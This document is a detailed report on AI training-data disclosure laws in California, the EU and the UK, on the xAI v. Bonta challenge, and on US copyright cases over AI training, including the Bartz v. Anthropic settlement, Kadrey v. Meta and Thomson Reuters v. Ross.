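The objection is stronger for general image generators. The hardest word to apply is "reliably". Suppose a generator as busy as Grok receives three million forbidden requests in 11 days and its filter stops 99.9% of them. The 3,000 images that get through would be a disaster for the people in them, yet the filter could either pass or fail under the text. If lawmakers had set a maximum failure rate, providers would have tuned their filters to whatever test measured it, and the figure would soon have been out of date. Laws on product safety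 and negligence have long relied on reasonableness for the same reason, and courts have defined the term case by case.

That process takes years, and companies need to know sooner what the authorities will accept. The guidelines could help by describing what kinds of photographs and prompts regulators will use to test a generator, how many attempts they will make and how quickly they expect providers to fix reported failures. Vergnolle asks whether Europe would do better to enforce the rules it already has, such as the Digital Services Act, than to add new ones. However, that law's strictest duties apply only to platforms designated as very large, so it offers little against a nudification site without that designation. The EU now has two laws it can use against Grok but has not yet reached a decision under either.

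## Laws that make developers describe their training data

A tester can find out whether an app undresses people by uploading a volunteer's photograph. Testing whether a developer trained a model on a particular novel is much harder, because the model may never reproduce a line of it. California and the EU instead require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but don't require them to ask anyone's permission to use it.

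Suppose a novelist suspects that a chatbot's developer trained it on her book. The law professor Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that copyright owners have to prove a developer used their work before they can win a case, and that owners who would rather sell a licence need the same information. Ideally, the novelist would learn whether the training data included her book, which models were trained on it, and where the developer got its copy.

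### What California and the EU require

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that Californians can use, free or paid, and reaches back to systems released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website before it releases a system, and again before each substantial update. The statute lists twelve topics, which appear in the court order that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces. A developer must cover, among other things:

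- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a range
- whether the datasets include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- when the developer collected them, and whether it is still collecting

The first version of the bill would have required more disclosure. Shen and colleagues found that lawmakers changed "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after opponents complained about trade secrets and vague terms. Lawmakers also let developers give dataset sizes as ranges, and exempted some systems, such as those that only operate aircraft.

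The EU's version, Article 53 of the AI Act, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks and underlie most chatbots. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template, though they have until August 2027 for models already on the market when the rule took effect. The template is more specific than California's list. It asks providers to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper's site could well be listed, but a novelist's own site, with a few sample chapters, would almost certainly be too small. A large pirate library might be listed, which would strongly suggest that the developer had her book, though the list wouldn't include the library's titles.

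The two laws differ most in enforcement. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The office checks whether the summary meets the requirements, but the Act's preamble rules out checking the training data work by work for copyright problems.

AB 2013 names no enforcer and sets no penalty of its own. California's Attorney General would probably have to sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which Shen and colleagues say has a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. They doubt that the state has the expertise for such cases, but its Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the requirement, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

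The novelist could sue under the same law herself, but only if she lost money because the developer failed to disclose what it used. That would be difficult to show, because her loss comes from the copying. Even if she succeeded, she could get only a court order or her money back, not the penalty. The EU's Act doesn't expressly let individuals sue.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's summary for California is short and covers its systems together. It divides the data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data. It also dates the start of collection to around 2018. Google's statement is also short and covers products from Gemini to YouTube. Google acknowledges that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". xAI names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party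 material.

Anthropic's document is the most detailed of those Shen and colleagues compared. The company tries to address every topic on the list and gives some information about how it acquired and processed its data. Even so, Shen and colleagues concluded that none of the disclosures was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

The novelist learns almost nothing from these documents about her book. "Public material" could mean her blog, a newspaper's review of the novel or a pirated copy that anyone can download. Google's "may include" is true whether or not Google used her book. Nearly every model trained on much of the web has trained on copyrighted text, so a developer that used her novel and one that didn't would both answer yes to California's copyright question.

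Popular AI suggests that the summaries can still provide leads, such as the name of a dataset or the period in which a company collected it. If a developer names a public dataset, the novelist can download it and search for her book herself. AB 2013 calls for the "sources or owners" of datasets, which could be read as requiring developers to name them. OpenAI and xAI gave broad categories instead. Whether this is enough depends on what "high-level" means, and by January 2026 the Attorney General had issued no guidance on that.

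### Why the novelist needs a yes or no

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures into levels by what the developer hands over. Level 1 covers two kinds of description, and Level 2 covers three kinds of access to the data.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the novelist could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | A description of the data, such as its size and whether it includes copyrighted works | That the model trained on somebody's books |
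| 1b: supply chain | How the developer got the data, such as by licence, purchase or scraping | Whether the developer licensed books in general |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no about one document | Whether the developer used her book |
| 2b: subset access | Some of the data, or samples of it | Whether her book is in the sample |
| 2c: full access | All the data | Whether the developer used her book, and in what form |

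Shen and colleagues matched each purpose of disclosure to the lowest level that would achieve it. A customer who wants to avoid models trained on personal data needs only Level 1a, as long as the disclosure is true. An author who wants to protect her copyright needs Level 2a, because her legal rights cover one particular work. The California and EU laws require disclosure only up to Level 1. As of January 2026, Shen and colleagues knew of no law that required membership access.

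A sample of the training data is a poor substitute for a full list of the documents. If a developer published a random 1% of its documents, a novel that appears once in the data would have a 99% chance of being left out, so its absence from the sample would be almost no evidence that the developer had not used it.

Membership access would also be harder to provide than it sounds. A developer could search the training data for the novelist's text, but an exact search misses translations and scanned copies with spelling errors. A loose search can produce false matches, because reviews and fan sites may quote famous passages from the novel even if the developer never had the book. The model's output is not conclusive evidence either, because research that Shen and colleagues cite found that models can produce a passage word for word without having trained on it, by joining fragments from elsewhere.

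A developer might also fear that rivals would reconstruct its dataset by submitting every title in a library catalogue to the service and recording the answers. Letting authors ask only about their own works would reduce this risk, but someone would then have to check who owns each work.

A developer's description of its training data also has to be true. One check is a *canary*, a unique invented sentence that an author adds to her text before anyone collects it. If a model later completes the sentence correctly, its developer almost certainly trained on the text, but this method can't help with books already in circulation. Cryptography might help by forcing a developer to commit to a dataset before training and later prove that it used nothing else. But changing a single comma in a document changes its cryptographic code, so this works only for exact copies.

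For now, a lawsuit is an author's best way to see the data. A federal court has let copyright owners who sued OpenAI inspect its training data, but an author usually wants this information before she decides whether to sue. Even a lawsuit may not reveal everything. In a case over magazines, Meta identified only nine issues spanning 17 years as training data for one of its AI tools. The judge told Meta's lawyer in September 2026 that the chance it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. If a court that can punish a party can't be sure it has the full list, a regulator reading a web page is unlikely to get one.

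### Why a developer may prefer to break the rule

An accurate, detailed summary helps people who want to sue the developer. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may therefore rationally prefer to break a weakly enforced disclosure rule, because the penalty for not disclosing can be much smaller than the copyright or privacy liability that disclosure invites. New York employers face the same choice when a bias audit produces bad results.

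Suppose a developer trained on 10,000 registered novels without a licence, and naming its sources would raise its chance of losing a copyright case by five percentage points. US courts can normally award at least $750 for each infringed work, or $7.5 million here, so publishing a summary of its training data would cost the developer $375,000 on average. If it publishes nothing and the state treats this as one violation, the penalty is at most $2,500.

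The penalty would match the cost of disclosure only if a court counted 150 violations. California's law leaves courts to decide what counts as a violation. A court might count a missing summary as one violation, or as one for each Californian who used the system. The second count would make failing to publish a summary extremely expensive. Until a court decides, a developer can't be sure that breaking the law is cheap.

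Most developers can avoid both silence and full disclosure by publishing a vague summary of their training data. This carries little risk, because it lets them claim compliance and gives copyright owners nothing they could use in court. Shen and colleagues expect some developers to list thousands of sources instead, without indicating which ones matter.

Larger fines would help prevent missing summaries, but a standard form would do more to prevent vague ones. California's earlier rules for companies' privacy disclosures also lacked a standard form, and critics called the results "functionally useless". The EU has both a template and larger fines, so its summaries should be harder to fill with generalities.

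These disclosure laws don't matter much if training on books turns out to be lawful without a licence. A developer could then disclose everything safely, and a novelist would know that it had used her book but have no claim against it.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The next day it published its own brief summary, which it described as revealing no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require more, and in January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on.

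xAI's property argument relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property. xAI argues that choosing data is a large part of building a good model, so rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. This doesn't fully answer xAI's argument, because a selection can be secret even if every item in it is public, just as a recipe can be secret even if its ingredients are ordinary.

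The law reaches back to 2022, which may help xAI. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that courts ask whether an owner could reasonably expect its information to stay confidential when the owner developed it, and the law didn't exist when developers built the older models. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries without apparent difficulty, which made it harder to argue that compliance destroys trade secrets.

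xAI also argued that the law breaches the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Much depends on how strictly a court examines the law. Under *strict scrutiny*, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and fits it tightly, and few laws survive. An intermediate test, known as *Central Hudson*, applies to much commercial speech. The state then needs a substantial interest, and the law must advance it directly without being more extensive than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures that don't burden a business unduly.

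Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found xAI's trade secret claims too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the company acknowledged that many AI developers use overlapping datasets and never alleged that its own data or cleaning methods were unusual.

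He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information that helps them choose between competing AI products. He therefore applied the intermediate test. According to the National Law Review, xAI had argued that customers care about how a product performs, not about the technical details of its training. The judge replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. For example, someone who wants medical information might reasonably ask whether the developer used medical data.

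xAI's point has more merit than the judge recognized. Shen and colleagues observe that developers can correct for flawed data during training, for example by giving more weight to under-represented examples. Representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, so a customer who wants to know how well a chatbot answers medical questions would learn more from tests of its answers than from a description of its data.

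The ruling was only a partial victory for California. The judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but an injunction requires that winning be likely. He noted that satisfying consumers' curiosity is generally not a good enough reason to compel speech, and left open whether evidence would show that the summaries serve a more important purpose. He also found the law probably clear enough to be constitutional. xAI had objected that the statute doesn't define "dataset", but it used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

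xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argues that the judge recognised the weakness of the state's only stated interest but still refused the injunction by speculating that California might later show a better one, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and help people compare systems and see where their biases might come from. It adds that xAI has not identified a single trade secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state. In Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) it argues for a relaxed test, because such laws add to the accurate information available to the public.

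The court heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. By 28 November the court hadn't ruled, and the law remains in effect. The ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but a broad ruling for xAI could endanger many other laws. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, strict scrutiny of compelled disclosure would put nearly any disclosure law at risk.

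California's lawyers stress that the law requires only high-level descriptions, which is the state's best defence against xAI's trade-secret claim. But it also means that no author will find her own book in a summary. A published list of works would help authors much more, but it would strengthen xAI's case. As a compromise, a law might require developers to tell an author whether they used her book, which would reveal much less to competitors than a published list. Another California law, SB 53, lets AI developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish, but under a similar rule for training data, a developer might claim that the name of every dataset is a secret.

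Summaries can also help people other than authors. The Center for AI and Digital Policy argues that removing certain material from training data is probably the best protection against models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it unless the developer describes its data. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their datasets, which covers part of what outsiders need to know, but a one-line answer wouldn't be enough.

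### Britain's fight over transparency

In Britain, authors and musicians have asked for transparency mainly to enforce copyright. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The consultation received 11,520 responses (Wilkins 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*), and the creative industries overwhelmingly rejected the plan.

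The dispute then moved to an unrelated bill on data. In May and June 2025 the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, repeatedly voted for amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member, that would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they used. The House of Commons, where the government has a majority, rejected them each time. Kidron's supporters argued that British law already let copyright owners act against unlicensed commercial training, but that owners couldn't do so without knowing who had copied what. The government preferred to settle all the copyright questions about AI together.

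The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that June, without a duty to disclose. As a compromise, it required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects within nine months.

The UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 18 March, the last day allowed. The government no longer preferred the opt-out plan, but it didn't choose another. Fairhurst (2026), in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, writes that the government had "essentially binned all of its options" to see how lawsuits, the economy and other countries' rules developed. The government also announced a review of how creators can control the use of their works online, including best practice on "input transparency", which is voluntary unless Parliament makes it law.

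Campaigners went back to the government the following month. In a petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose copyrighted works in enough detail for creators to identify their own, enforce their rights and negotiate licences. Shen and colleagues found that authors need something similar. The petition passed 10,000 signatures, which obliges the government to respond. On 27 August the government replied that it was still considering what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide, and that it hadn't ruled out a legal duty.

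Members of Parliament are also waiting for the review. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (13 October 2026), Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the committee on culture and media, asked when it would appear and which minister was now responsible for the subject.

Even a full list of works might not be enough for a British case, because British copyright law covers copying in the UK and most large developers train their models elsewhere. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion during the 2025 trial because it couldn't show that the training took place in Britain. To help authors in Britain, a disclosure duty would have to cover where the copying happened as well as which works the developer copied, or Parliament would have to extend copyright to models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

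## Books, copyright suits and payment in the United States

If a developer trained on the novelist's book without asking, her claim in the United States depends on *fair use*, a doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying. American statutes don't specify whether training needs a licence, so judges decide case by case, and they disagree. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, has agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, which Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit. The settlement resolves claims over pirated books but doesn't give Anthropic permission for future training.

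### How Anthropic got its books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, filed *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 19 August 2024, according to drwebdomain.blog's *Media Roundup & Statements* (2025). William Alsup, the federal judge in San Francisco who first handled the case, set out the facts in his ruling of 23 June 2025. In 2021 Anthropic downloaded Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and then at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis (LibGen). In 2022 it took at least two million more from a second site, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It kept them all, including books it had decided never to train on, in a central library.

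Anthropic later spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled separately on each thing the company had done:

- Training Claude on books was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative", because the model learned from the books in order to write something different.
- Scanning the printed books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought, and the company didn't share the scans.
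- Building a permanent library out of pirated copies was not fair use, and a jury would decide what Anthropic owed for it.

On this reasoning, a developer can buy a used paperback of the novelist's book for a few dollars, scan it and train on it. The novelist can't refuse, and she earns nothing from the sale.

### The damages Anthropic faced at trial

American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim *statutory damages*, a sum per work within limits fixed by law, without proving what they lost. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Multiplying that number by each legal limit gives the range:

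| Sum per work | When it applies | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Minimum if the copier proves it had no reason to think it was infringing | $96 million |
| $750 | Ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| $30,000 | Ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72.4 billion |

A company that downloaded books from well-known pirate sites would have struggled to qualify for the $200 minimum, so damages would realistically have ranged from $362 million to $72.4 billion. The settlement comes to about $3,100 per work, roughly four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum.

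Some authors objected that the settlement was too small. The court replied that they might have won nothing at trial, and that a very large verdict could have exceeded constitutional limits on damages. Anthropic had also asked an appeals court to undo the class action, which would have left each author to sue alone. If the authors had a 50% chance of winning, they would have needed an average award of more than $6,200 per work to expect more from a trial than from the settlement. The court noted that the most common award in copyright cases is $750.

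### What the settlement bought

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. In return for Anthropic's payment, the settlement releases the company from claims over its past "AI inputs", meaning the pirating and copying of the listed works before 25 August 2025. The authors keep any claims about what Claude produces and about anything Anthropic did from that date on.

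The settlement therefore doesn't license any future training. Several objectors asked the court to add a licensing scheme, and others wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources, but the court ruled that these requests went beyond the scope of the settlement. If Anthropic trains on one of the listed novels in future, it will still need either the owner's permission or a fair use defence. Alsup's ruling on training still stands, but Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that it doesn't bind other courts.

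Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries. It told the court that no part of them was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is right, most of the $1.5 billion is compensation for books that Anthropic stored but did not use to train those models.

The settlement covers far fewer works than the seven million files downloaded, partly because some files were duplicates and partly because it excludes any book without a standard book number or a timely registration at the U.S. Copyright Office. Eight Italian publishers were among those who objected. The court replied, correctly, that owners of excluded books keep their claims, but those claims are of limited use. Without timely registration, owners can't get statutory damages, and the provable loss from one pirated copy may be little more than the price of the book.

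For books on the list, the settlement works like an opt-out system. An owner who did nothing lost the right to sue and received no money unless a co-owner filed a claim. Notices were sent to addresses for the owners of 99.5% of the works and not returned as undeliverable. By 16 April 2026, people had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. That rate is very high for a class action, but it left almost 42,000 works unclaimed. Owners of only 1,802 works opted out in time.

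Even a good notice campaign misses people. One author in Mexico, who speaks Spanish and couldn't understand the English notice, heard about the settlement from a friend the day after the opt-out deadline. She then had a stroke and filed seven weeks late. The judge excused her but refused to excuse an entertainment lawyer who missed the deadline by more than four months, because the administrator had mailed him three notices.

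In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the settlement replaced a property rule with a liability rule. The law gave each owner a right to refuse the copying, but once Anthropic had copied the books, nearly all the owners were left with a standard price that lawyers had negotiated and a judge had approved.

### Who gets the money

Each work's share goes to whoever owns the rights, usually an author, a publisher or both. For most trade books, the share is split evenly unless the claimants point to a contract that says otherwise. For educational works, the split follows the contract. A court-appointed official settles disputes.

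The lawyers first asked for $300 million and then for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín refused to award a percentage of the fund because even the lower figure was 6.9 times the value of the hours they had worked or expected to work. If she had granted the $187.5 million in full, about $2,700 per work would have remained after costs. A novelist who splits the payment evenly with her publisher should therefore receive at least about $1,300, and probably more, because the money for unclaimed works goes to those who filed claims.

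Authors may have to wait for their payments from the Anthropic settlement. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. Writer Beware reports that several people have appealed, and *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* explains that payments to authors can't begin until the courts resolve any appeals.

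### Four factors and three cases

American judges weigh four factors in a fair use case:

1. The purpose and character of the use. It helps the copier if the use is *transformative*, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

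Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favour each side, and the first and fourth usually decide the case. Courts have applied them to AI training in two cases besides *Bartz*. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the publisher of a legal research service sued a start-up that had used its material to train a competing search tool. The table shows which side each factor favoured in the trial courts.

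| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* | *Ross* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Developer | Owner | Developer | Owner |
| Nature of the work | Owner | Owner | Owner | Developer |
| Amount taken | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Market effect | Developer | Owner | Developer, on the evidence presented | Owner |
| Outcome | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

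Copying a whole book didn't count against training in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, because a model needs full texts to learn from and the public never sees the copies. The judge in *Ross* reasoned similarly. According to the law firm FKKS, he focused on what reached the public, and Ross's users never saw any of the publisher's text.

### Kadrey v. Meta and the flooded market

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court as Alsup, ruled for Meta on 25 June 2025, two days after the *Bartz* ruling. He agreed that training is highly transformative but thought it would often be illegal anyway because of the fourth factor. He considered three kinds of market harm.

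The first was that Llama might reproduce the plaintiffs' books, but it output no more than about 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract the text.

The authors' second argument was that they had lost the fees Meta would have paid for a licence. Chhabria and Alsup both refused to count these fees because the argument is circular. No unlicensed copier has paid for a licence, so if the missing fee were enough to show market harm, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

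The third was *market dilution*. A model trained on romance novels can produce thousands of new ones, and readers may buy these instead of a novelist's book even if none of them copies a sentence from it. Chhabria thought this could defeat fair use in many cases. But the authors had barely argued it and had no evidence, while Meta had expert analysis that found no effect on their sales. He stressed that he ruled for Meta because these authors had made the wrong arguments, and that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

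Alsup had rejected dilution, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to competing books. Copyright, he wrote, doesn't exist "to protect authors against competition" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use*). Chhabria thought the school comparison was poor, because no teacher enables one person to produce an enormous number of competing books in a fraction of the usual time. The disagreement is partly factual, and sales data could help settle it. If AI-written novels take a measurable share of the romance market, authors who sue later will have the evidence that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lacked.

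The judges also disagreed about piracy. Meta, like Anthropic, had downloaded books from LibGen, but Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training and therefore as part of the same transformative use. Alsup treated Anthropic's library as a separate use. This disagreement explains much of why Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion while Meta won, though Anthropic had also kept books it didn't intend to train on. Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them.

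### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Westlaw, the legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, adds *headnotes* to court opinions. These are short summaries of points of law, written by editors. The opinions are free for anyone to use, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes. Ross Intelligence built a search engine that took a legal question in plain language and returned passages from a bank of about ten million opinions.

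To train Ross's program, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages, which the contractor graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor used Westlaw headnotes to frame thousands of the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. So the program learned which passage answers which question largely from the work of Westlaw's editors.

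The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left fair use to a jury in 2023, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, the Third Circuit was the first American appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use.

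The opinion is narrower than some of the coverage suggests. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges concluded that the use was not fair because Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross's advertisements compared its tool directly with Westlaw, its executives hoped the tool would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. The opinion also notes that the tool wasn't generative AI, because it returned existing passages and wrote nothing new. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the opinion more broadly, as a rule that training isn't fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging.

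The ruling does help owners on licence fees. Mills quotes the court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text is "rapidly developing", and Thomson Reuters was already training its own search tools on them. The court accepted that a market can exist even if nobody else has bought a licence yet. This appears to conflict with Alsup and Chhabria, who refused to count lost training fees. The cases may be reconcilable, because both California judges had already found the use transformative, and copyright doesn't entitle an owner to fees for transformative uses. Ross's use wasn't transformative, so its unpaid fees could count. On that reading, whether the licensing market matters depends on the first factor.

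Both sides see the decision as important for generative AI. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the view stated in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad access to their work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied *merger*, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That is arguably true of a one-sentence statement of a legal rule, but Bibas had found that there are many ways to state a point of law.

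The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but authors have brought their main suits against chatbot makers in California and New York. A judge in either state could still follow the decision if a chatbot competes closely with what it trained on, as a legal assistant trained on legal summaries would. The decision is harder to apply to a general chatbot trained on novels, because its maker doesn't sell novels. Some of its users do, so the argument returns to dilution.

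Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the pending cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning almost immediately. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports that owners filed eight new AI copyright suits that month.

### The licensing market

Developers began paying for text before any of these rulings. The Associated Press licensed part of its news archive to OpenAI in July 2023. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, made a deal with OpenAI that the newspaper valued at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, licensed its journalism to Amazon in May 2025.

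These prices are weak evidence of what permission to train is worth on its own, because news deals often also include current articles, the right to display them in a chatbot's answers and an end to the threat of a lawsuit. The money goes to the publisher, which normally owns what its staff write. Reporters get a share only if their contracts or unions secure one.

Book authors often keep rights that their publishers need before they can sell a licence. In November 2024, HarperCollins asked some of its non-fiction authors whether Microsoft could train AI on their books for three years. Microsoft would pay $5,000 per title, and the author would receive half. Authors could refuse, which kept their books out of the deal. The Authors Guild, a writers' association, welcomed the choice but argued that the publisher's half was too much.

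Informa, the parent company of the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft in May 2024 that brought in an initial $10 million. Many Taylor & Francis authors learned of the deal from the news, and the publisher gave them no way to opt out. Academic authors commonly sign over their copyright, so the publisher held the right to refuse. Input permission protects the copyright holder, who may not be the author.

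An author in the HarperCollins scheme received $2,500 for a three-year licence, probably more than most authors will get per book from Anthropic for past piracy. But Microsoft chose the books it wanted, while the settlement covers nearly half a million regardless of quality. If a developer paid HarperCollins' full price of about $5,000 for every work on the settlement list, it would owe $2.4 billion for three years of use. Buying a used copy of each at $10 would cost about $5 million. Given that gap, few developers will pay to license ordinary published books if Alsup's view of scanning and training prevails. They will still pay for text they can't buy in a shop, such as private archives and fresh news.

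### The case for requiring a licence

Copyright owners argue mainly that they lose markets. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) described two losses, the customers who switched to a substitute and the fees the company could have earned by licensing its text for training. Some object that counting lost licence fees is circular. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025), filed by law professors in support of the company, answers by pointing to the market for AI licences. If developers already pay such fees, a court doesn't have to assume a fee that nobody would pay. Each licence a developer buys strengthens this argument and makes its unlicensed copying elsewhere a little harder to defend.

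The circularity objection still has some force, because developers may be buying licences only to avoid being sued while the law is uncertain. If so, the market for licences doesn't prove that the law requires them. A court would have to ask whether developers would still pay if they were sure that training was fair use. For ordinary books, the price gap suggests that many wouldn't.

Owners can also argue that developers can afford to pay. Meta had expected its generative AI products to earn hundreds of billions of dollars over the following decade. Chhabria wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies claim, "they will figure out a way to compensate copyright holders".

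### The case against

Developers reply that licensing can't work at the scale they need, because nobody can identify many of the owners. Meta also argued that no single book measurably improved its models. But one novel may add almost nothing even if all novels together add a great deal. That leaves each author with very little bargaining power, which is a better argument for collective licences than for paying nothing.

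Google prefers to let publishers opt out of AI training. According to PYMNTS, the company compared training on public web pages to an art student walking through a gallery in a June 2026 paper. It suggested that publishers who object can say so in a file that web crawlers read, and it urged governments to regulate outputs, not inputs. Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade group, objects that copyright "is not an opt-out regime".

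The argument from competition is stronger than it may look. Only a handful of companies can train the largest models, the law professor Daryl Lim told PYMNTS, and expensive licences would make it harder for others to join them. *Ross* shows the problem on a smaller scale. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*, the start-up asked Thomson Reuters for a licence and was refused. An owner with a right to refuse can use it to keep a rival out of the market. Thomson Reuters, meanwhile, trained its own AI on the same headnotes. A compulsory licence would have prevented the refusal, but it would also have taken away every other owner's right to refuse, including the novelist's.

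However, Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions from the free opinions. One witness said the headnotes were just "an easy way" to frame them. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reports that Ross also told the appeals court that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. That is a weak argument for a legal search engine, though governments may take it more seriously for general models.

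Sterne Kessler, a law firm that followed the argument, notes that the same court had been more lenient about copying in April 2026, when it found that UpCodes had probably shown fair use. UpCodes is a website that republishes technical standards written into building codes. It copied the standards word for word, but their owner hadn't proved that the site took away its customers. American law therefore allows a good deal of copying without permission, and how much often depends on the owner's evidence of harm.

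### How authors found out

Disclosure law played no part in *Bartz*. California's AB 2013 took effect sixteen months after the authors sued and four months after they settled.

The first leads came from disclosures that no law required. A published description of the Pile, a large public collection of training text, listed Books3 among its contents, and Anthropic had acknowledged using the Pile. In September 2023 *The Atlantic* put a searchable version of Books3 online, so authors could look up their names and see which of their books it included. This resembled the membership access that Shen and colleagues found in no current law, but it covered only one dataset and couldn't show which companies had used it.

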